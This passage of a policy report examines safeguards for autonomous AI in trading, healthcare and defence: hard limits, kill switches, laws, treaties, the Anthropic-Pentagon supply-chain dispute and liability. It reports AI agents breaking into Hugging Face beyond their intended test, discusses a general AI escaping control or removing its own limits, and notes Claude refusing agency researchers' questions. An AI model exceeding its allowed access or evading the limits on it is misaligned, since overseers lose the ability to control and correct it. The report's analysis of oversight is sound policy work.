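The crash depended partly on the simulation's assumptions. When each agent decided at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after the headline in only 13 per cent of runs, though 600 did so in 97 per cent. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash. That is about 1 per cent of the accounts with trading agents that the broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to trade the same share in the same way. The simulation also applied the controls to every agent, whereas in a real market each broker or exchange would have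 to install them.

The results are still good evidence for placing limits outside the model, because those limits don't depend on how well the model reasons. A general AI could defeat them only by changing them or finding another route to the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found such routes, so a limit on the agent's own computer is weaker than one at the exchange, pharmacy or missile launcher that carries out the order.

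### What should happen after the system stops?

Hospitals and armed forces can use the same eight safeguards, and some already do. Wang and Saxena point out that hospital ordering systems block doses outside a safe range, and that a pharmacist can hold a prescription. They warn against replacing such checks with instructions that someone might persuade the AI to ignore. The table gives one possible use of each safeguard in each field.

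| Safeguard | Healthcare | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The pharmacy's software rejects any dose above a fixed maximum | The launcher cannot fire into a corridor reserved for civilian aircraft |
| Approval threshold | A clinician must approve any decision to end care early | An officer must approve any attack on a building |
| Circuit breaker | An insurer's refusals pause if the daily rate jumps | Automated responses pause after five in an hour |
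| Kill switch | A nurse can return all of a ward's drug pumps to manual control | A commander can return every battery to manual control |
| Narrow permissions | The software can renew a prescription but not start one | Targeting software can read sensor data but not send a launch order |
| Delay or reversal | Cover ends three days after the patient receives notice | A drone can abandon its attack until the last moment |
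| Staged autonomy | The software handles skin creams before it handles blood thinners | A battery uses automatic mode on a test range before it does so near friendly aircraft |
| Independent fallback | Staff keep paper charts and practise using them | A trained crew can fire using a separate radar |

Stopping an autonomous system is less likely to be safe in healthcare and national security than in trading. A trading agent that stops may miss a profit, but a drug pump that stops may kill the patient, and an air-defence battery that stops may let a missile through. Designers therefore have to decide in advance on a safe default, which is what the system should do when someone stops it.

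A trading agent should cancel its unfilled orders, place no new ones and keep what it owns until a person takes over. Wang and Saxena's results support keeping the shares, at least when many agents hold the same ones. This default is riskier for a firm that trades with borrowed money, because its losses can keep growing while the agent does nothing.

In healthcare, a stopped system should return to the last treatment or cover that a clinician approved rather than keep its current settings, since the AI's latest change may be the reason someone stopped it. The default also has to remain safe until staff can reach every patient. If three nurses need ten minutes for each of 30 patients, the last patient will wait about 100 minutes. A treatment that becomes dangerous after half an hour without adjustment would need more staff or a different default.

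In defence, a weapon should continue to track targets and warn its crew, but fire only when a person orders it to. The setting has to turn off automatic firing completely, unlike the standby order of 2003, which left the Patriot batteries in automatic mode. However, a crew operating the weapon manually may stop fewer missiles, especially if it rarely practises. In the earlier drone example, the pause after five automated responses would have stopped the conflict before either side started jamming signals, but only if both sides' software had paused.

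### A kill switch for the whole market

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly reported that the Bank of England was exploring kill switches, but Breeden raised the idea as a research question and did not describe a design.

One question is who would press the switch to halt trading. An exchange can act quickly, but it controls only its own market, and traders could move to another. A central bank or regulator could consider the whole market, but it would need powers over every exchange involved and staff ready to act within minutes. Even then, traders abroad could continue to sell related shares or currencies. An official might also hesitate, because the cost of an unnecessary halt would be obvious and it would be impossible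 to prove that a necessary one had prevented a crash.

It is also unclear what evidence would justify a halt. Prices can fall quickly because of real bad news, and an exchange usually can't tell whether a person or an AI chose to place an order. OpenAI needed more than a week to recognise its own agents at Hugging Face, so regulators probably couldn't identify a faulty model while the market was still falling. To work in time, a switch would have to respond to prices and trading volumes, whatever their cause, which would make it a larger version of exchanges' existing circuit breakers. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that it would need to detect slower falls than the existing pause does.

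Open positions may be the hardest problem. Suppose a fund buys £100 million of shares and plans to sell £100 million of futures a moment later to protect against a fall in the market. If trading is halted between the two trades and the market reopens 5 per cent lower, the fund loses £5 million because it had not yet sold the futures. A halt might also prevent an investor from selling shares to repay a loan due that day, and the investor might sell something in another country instead.

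A regulator could let traders reduce their positions during the halt but not add to them. But if most of them own the same shares, they would want to sell and almost nobody would be allowed to buy. Traders who expected a halt might also sell early to avoid getting stuck, which would make the halt more likely. At Knight, stopping the software would not have been enough, because the firm still had to deal with billions of dollars of unwanted positions.

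A switch that stopped only AI agents would be more precise than a market-wide halt, but regulators would first need a reliable register of the accounts the agents used. The switch could also remove buyers, as happened in the flash crash when many firms paused their trading programs. Stopping individual agents at their brokers, before the whole market is in trouble, looks more promising. A market-wide halt could then be kept for cases where that fails.

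### Should anyone build fully autonomous AI?

Some researchers think that safeguards are not enough and that nobody should build fully autonomous AI. They define "fully autonomous" differently, so their proposals would prevent different things.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of AI autonomy. At the lowest, the AI's output has no effect on what the program does next. Each of the next three levels gives the AI control over something more: which path the program takes, which tools it uses, and when it continues or stops. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as they give up control, and that an agent with complete freedom to run code could override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous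 systems, over which people keep some control. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later.

Their argument rests on a review of research, products and marketing, so it does not measure how often accidents happen at each level. They also accept that some benefits grow with autonomy. For example, an agent that needs less guidance can do more for a disabled user.

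Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, object to systems that can set their own goals without responsible human oversight, not to autonomous AI in general. They argue that this rule should remain even as the technology improves. Some of their reasons, such as inherited human prejudice and disagreement about ethics, would apply to a very capable system too. They also cite a sharp rise in reported AI incidents from early 2023, although some of it probably reflects wider use of AI and more press coverage.

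Critics say people are a bottleneck and removing them would speed up progress. Adewumi and colleagues reply that people without a role would lose their sense of value and some of their own autonomy. That loss is real, but it would not persuade a patient waiting for a new drug. Their remedy also depends on human oversight, with all its weaknesses, and they leave developers and others to decide what responsible oversight should involve in each case.

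In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) objects to AI systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. The essay's website says nobody should build such systems until people can guarantee they are secure. It proposes tracking the computing power developers use, capping it by law and in hardware, and making developers strictly liable for harm.

In "What happens if we build AGI on our current path?", a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that competition will push executives and commanders to delegate more decisions until they only click "yes". He also argues that safeguards built into an AI cannot prevent harm from uses that its owner permits. This is a strong objection to relying on technical controls alone. For example, a limit can stop a claims program from refusing more than 500 patients a day, but the insurer could set that limit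 at 5,000.

None of the three proposals would have prevented the Knight Capital loss or the Arkansas cuts to home care, because the software in both cases was narrow and simple. Caps on computing power would limit an AI's abilities more directly than the authority people give it, so an institution could still give a permitted model full control of a bank account. The proposals therefore mainly address the more extreme risk that a general AI escapes human control, and institutions would still need the other safeguards for ordinary failures.

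How much we would lose from a ban depends on how many benefits require full autonomy. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that people can get almost everything they want from "Tool AI", which remains under human control. This seems plausible for the three fields in this report. An AI can renew prescriptions within fixed limits, and a missile-defence system can react in seconds without being able to set its own goals. It is less certain for scientific research, where an AI that could choose its own experiments and run for months might find treatments that a more limited system would miss.

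Suppose a ban costs *B* lives through slower progress and reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill *C* people by *d*. Counting only expected deaths, the ban is worthwhile when

*d × C > B*

| Lives lost through slower progress | Reduction in risk needed if the catastrophe would kill 10 million | Reduction needed if it would kill 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
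| 100,000, because Tool AI provides 90% of the benefits | 1 percentage point | 0.01 percentage points |

All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why people who agree about the dangers of present systems can disagree about a ban. Someone who thinks a general AI could kill a billion people, and that limited systems would provide most of the benefits, has reason to support a ban even if it would reduce the risk only very slightly, while a person who expects failures on the scale of Knight Capital has little reason to give up any medical progress for one.

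The strongest case against full autonomy concerns an agent's power to remove its own limits. An agent can trade, prescribe or intercept missiles within limits it cannot change and still provide most of the known benefits in those fields. Letting it change the limits would add little, and would make every safeguard that relies on them depend on the agent's own judgement.

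## What do laws and international agreements require?

Each of the two banks in the earlier example had a reason not to install a limit that an agent cannot change. A law that covered both banks could remove that reason. Finance, healthcare and defence all have rules on automated decisions, but some of the best-known are not legally binding.

| Field | Rule | Is it binding? | What a person does | What it leaves out |
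|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | US market access rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | Yes, on brokers | Sets the limits and reviews them | Approval of single orders |
| Finance | EU rules on algorithmic trading | Yes, on trading firms and exchanges | Watches trading and can cancel open orders | Approval of single orders |
| Finance | Financial Stability Board practices, October 2026 | No | Approves the actions that the firm's own triggers select | A common level for the triggers |
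| Healthcare | California's SB 1120 | Yes, on insurers the state regulates | Decides every refusal made on medical grounds | Medicare Advantage and many employers' plans |
| Healthcare and others | Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR | Yes | Reconsiders a fully automated decision if someone contests it | Decisions in which a person plays a real part |
| Healthcare and others | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Yes, but mostly from December 2027 | Understands, overrides and can stop the system | Military systems and many private insurance claims |
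| Defence | US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, inside the defence department | Uses "appropriate levels" of judgement | Approval of each strike |
| Defence | US law on nuclear policy, 2024 | It states a policy | Carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | Advice to the president |
| Defence | US–China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | No | Controls the decision to use them | All other weapons |
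| Defence | UN talks on autonomous weapons | No, and the result may not be either | Undecided | Undecided |
| All three | White House accord, September 2026 | No | Audits the developer's controls | Banks, hospitals and armies that use AI |
| All three | US–China incident channel | No | Warns the other government | Prevention |

### Limits on trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2010 market access rule requires a broker to block any order that would exceed a customer's preset credit limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Nobody has to approve individual orders, so a fully autonomous agent can trade lawfully if its orders pass the checks.

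The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's software ran out of control in 2012, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it. The $12 million penalty was less than 3 per cent of Knight's loss, so the loss was a much stronger deterrent than the fine. But losses deter a firm only when it bears the cost of its own mistakes, and an insurer that wrongly refuses care saves money.

The EU's rules cover any program, including an AI agent, that decides the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human intervention. Trading firms must test their programs, monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading after a sharp price movement. This is one of the few duties that deal with many systems acting together, since a halt works whichever firms caused the movement.

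### When must a bank's agent ask?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published its final practices for AI on 15 October 2026. It recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) explains that the amount of supervision should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is.

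The June draft suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees", according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The final version drops the idea and warns that agents "do not reason like humans". The change is sensible because personnel rules depend on people fearing dismissal and understanding what their employer obviously wouldn't want, and nobody can assume that an AI agent does either. The FSB also points out that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or instructions, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A trigger that suited the agent before such a change may therefore be wrong afterwards.

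Each firm chooses its own triggers for human approval. Suppose each bank's agent proposes 10,000 payments a day, of which 500 are above £10,000 and 20 are above £250,000. One bank could require approval for payments above £10,000 and another only for those above £250,000. Both could claim to follow the practices, but the second would need far fewer staff. The competitive pressure that led the two banks to remove their approval desks would then push banks to raise their triggers.

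The board cannot prevent this directly because its decisions have no legal force, according to the FSB's consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A national regulator could make the practices binding. The law firm Orrick (2026) says the board did not design the draft to address the risks of frontier AI models, the most capable systems available, although some of the practices would help.

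### Who may refuse care?

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's AI from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified clinician can make those decisions, and they must consider the patient's own medical history. The software may still approve requests. Arizona and Texas passed laws in 2025 that also restrict automated refusals.

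These laws let insurers keep most of the savings from automation. The insurer in the earlier example received 10,000 requests a day and needed about 208 reviewers to spend ten minutes on each. If software approves 90 per cent of the requests and clinicians decide the rest, it needs about 21. But the laws do not set a minimum time for each decision. A doctor who signed refusals in batches without reading the files would probably break the requirement to consider each patient's history, but a regulator would have to inspect the records to find out.

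State insurance laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, the private plans at issue in the UnitedHealth case, or to the many employer plans that federal law governs. However, Medicare's administrators told insurers in February 2024 guidance that they may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but cannot end the care based on that prediction alone. UnitedHealth's critics accuse it of ending care in almost exactly this way, though Gene Lokken's coverage ended in 2022, before the guidance.

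In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. This right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data face stricter conditions.

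Having an employee click "approve" may not stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a forecast of an 18-day stay could count as the decision if an insurer's staff almost always followed it. This application to health insurance is an inference, since the court ruled on credit.

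### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems for high-risk uses, as classed by the EU, so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act covers several conditions for useful supervision, but it sets no minimum review time and does little to give supervisors a reason to object.

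In healthcare, the list of high-risk uses includes systems that

- help public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services;
- assess risk and set prices for health insurance;
- sort emergency patients or calls by priority.

AI in medical devices can also be high-risk under a separate part of the act. The Arkansas home-care formula would fit the first item on the list if an EU country used it. A private insurer's software for refusing claims is harder to place, because refusing to pay for a treatment is a different decision from setting a customer's premium. Algorithmic trading is not on the list.

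These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, in most cases to December 2027. The delay gives companies time to prepare and regulators time to finish technical standards. It also lets insurers and hospitals adopt a generation of AI systems before the duties apply.

### How much judgement does a weapon need?

The AI Act excludes systems that countries use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Other law still applies to them, including international humanitarian law, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that following these rules is harder with an autonomous weapon, because the person who activates it may not know which target it will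 strike, or when and where.

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the defence department's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. For example, a commander can decide where to place an air-defence battery, when to activate it and what it may shoot at, and the battery can then fire by itself. Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before the department develops or fields them, but the directive exempts some defensive systems and lets the department waive the review in urgent cases. The department can also rewrite the directive without congressional approval.

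An act of Congress would be harder to change. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human responsibility and skills as the US armed forces adopt AI, but neither has passed (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

In December 2024, Congress passed a defence law stating that AI should not weaken the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A month earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the law nor the presidents' statement covers the advice a president receives.

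Presidents Trump and Xi apparently went further in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering "major military actions", a much narrower category. Every automatic launch by a Patriot battery would violate the broader wording, but the narrower wording probably wouldn't cover it.

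VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Neither country can therefore check the other's conduct against an agreed text. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on AI's advice unless governments define which decisions people must make.

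### The UN talks

A treaty would settle the wording, but countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing to negotiate one. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, its members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

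The UN talks on autonomous weapons now have a deadline and a product, but Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. If each of its 128 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be about 28 per cent.

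Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere by majority vote, as other countries did for landmines and cluster bombs. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine and cluster bomb treaties, and a ban on autonomous weapons would lose much of its value if the countries best able to build them stayed out.

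### Can a supplier limit military use?

A company that sells AI to a military could try to set limits in its contract. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, tried this in 2026. It wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

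When negotiations failed, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026. The decisions let the department bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic challenged both decisions, and two courts reached different results on the same facts.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
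| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won | The government won, by two votes to one |

The comparison draws on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The different laws explain the disagreement about intent, but not the third difference, which is about why officials acted as they did.

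The government argued that software might refuse to work during an operation and that people might die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said one possible operation would break its terms of use. The appeals court thought the government's concern was reasonable. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A supporter of the government could add that elected officials should decide how an army fights, and that a company's terms of use are a poor substitute for law.

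In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it would expose US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably hear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

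Under the appeals court's ruling, the government can treat a supplier's restrictions as a security risk even if the supplier has no hostile intent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The supplier can then lose its own contract and business with other contractors. The court did not order Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, so a supplier can still refuse a contract.

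Contractual limits on military AI are also weak if the buyer can go elsewhere. Suppose five companies could supply a suitable model and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of insisting on a ban on autonomous weapons. The chance that all five insist is about 3 per cent. A contract can stop an army from using one company's model in a weapon, but the army can usually use another company's instead. If a contract allows any lawful use, the protection depends on rules such as Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons.

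### Promises about the most capable systems

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, signed a one-page accord with the White House. They promised four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes:

1. controls that monitor models in training and in use, partly to stop them from hacking other systems;
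2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an outside auditor;
4. an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

These layers address some of the failures that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. But the accord has no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". It applies to the companies that develop AI, so it does not affect how a bank or hospital uses a model.

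In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, though an auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. The accord would be stronger if the companies had to publish the audits.

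According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the White House also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. President Trump announced the group on 4 October, so the report is due in early February.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Before travelling to China in November, US Treasury Secretary Bessent still said the talks aimed to establish a direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also hoped the two countries would share good practice in testing advanced models.

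The channel could help when a government knows what has happened and has time to call. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank, for example, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But a government cannot explain an incident it does not understand, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents at Hugging Face. Officials also could not call in time to stop the two drone forces in the earlier example.

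### Rules for one firm at a time

Most of these rules require each organisation to control its own system. This is practical because a regulator can inspect a firm and fine it, but it does not address the harm that many lawful systems can cause by acting alike. As with caps on individual agents, every broker can stay within its limit while the combined total grows dangerously large.

In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) listed correlated behaviour in markets among the main AI risks to financial stability, and concluded that existing rules cover many of the risks but might need to go further, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. Trading halts on exchanges and Britain's powers over shared suppliers help, but both apply only to finance.

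The AI Act comes closer to covering all three fields because it separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. However, each developer assesses its own models, so nobody has to check whether different companies' models make the same mistakes.

A regulator could test for this by giving the same difficult cases to the systems that several banks or insurers use and comparing their answers. It would need permission to test each system and enough staff to repeat the tests after every major update.

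### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

Suppose a bank's AI agent sends a customer's £50,000 to a company that then goes bankrupt. Nobody can sue the agent, because the law does not treat it as a person. The customer might claim compensation from the bank, the bank from the firm that built the agent, and that firm from the developer of the underlying model, but each contract may limit what the next company owes.

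Courts have had little trouble deciding simple cases. Companies will usually be held responsible for the information their software gives customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this argument.

Liability is harder to decide when the company took reasonable care and the agent did something nobody expected. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. The choice of rule affects whether a company uses the agent at all, as an invented example illustrates.

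| Per year | Negligence rule | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Wages the bank saves with a carefully run agent | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| Compensation for £200,000 of harm to customers | £0 | £200,000 |
| The bank's gain or loss from using the agent | £150,000 gain | £50,000 loss |

In this case the agent does more harm than good, but the bank uses it under the negligence rule because customers bear the harm. Under strict liability, the bank would have to pay for that harm, so it would not use the agent. But strict liability could also discourage the use of helpful agents if an organization, such as a hospital, had to pay for their mistakes but received only a small part of their benefits.

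The EU has moved part of the way towards strict liability. Its revised product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as the misdirected £50,000. The European Commission also proposed a law to make it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

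The question is more open in the United States. According to Baker Botts, the Super Intelligence Force is considering whether and how existing liability laws can be used to hold AI companies accountable. Hacking laws are hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers. They generally require intent, and a developer that thought its agents were in a closed test did not intend a break-in. The victim might still win a civil claim by showing that the developer ignored warnings.

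### Is existing law enough?

Many companies and some officials think governments need few new laws for AI. GFMA (2026), a response to the FSB's draft from a trade association for large financial firms, asks for technology-neutral principles rather than detailed instructions. According to Baker Botts, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has said he will strictly enforce existing laws against misconduct and has warned that AI companies could use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

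Several cases support the view that general laws can cover AI decisions. The market access rule does not mention AI, but it applied to Knight Capital. The UnitedHealth case rests on an ordinary insurance contract, and the Arkansas ruling rests on a duty to give public notice. Humanitarian law applies to a missile whether a person or a program chose the target. General rules also last longer than detailed ones. The FSB dropped the phrase "synthetic employees" after four months, and a law that used it would have been much harder to correct.

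But many general laws help only after someone has suffered harm, noticed it and sued. The UnitedHealth case is still undecided after three years. SB 1120 is more useful to a patient who needs care this week, because it requires a clinician to decide before care is refused.

Some general laws also depend on what a person intended or agreed to. US antitrust law prohibits agreements to fix prices, so it may not cover pricing programs that collude without an agreement. In war, a commander usually commits a crime only by acting with intent or knowledge, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove if an autonomous weapon unexpectedly struck a school. Both laws are written to be neutral about technology, but they work less well when a machine makes the decision because they require a state of mind that no person had.
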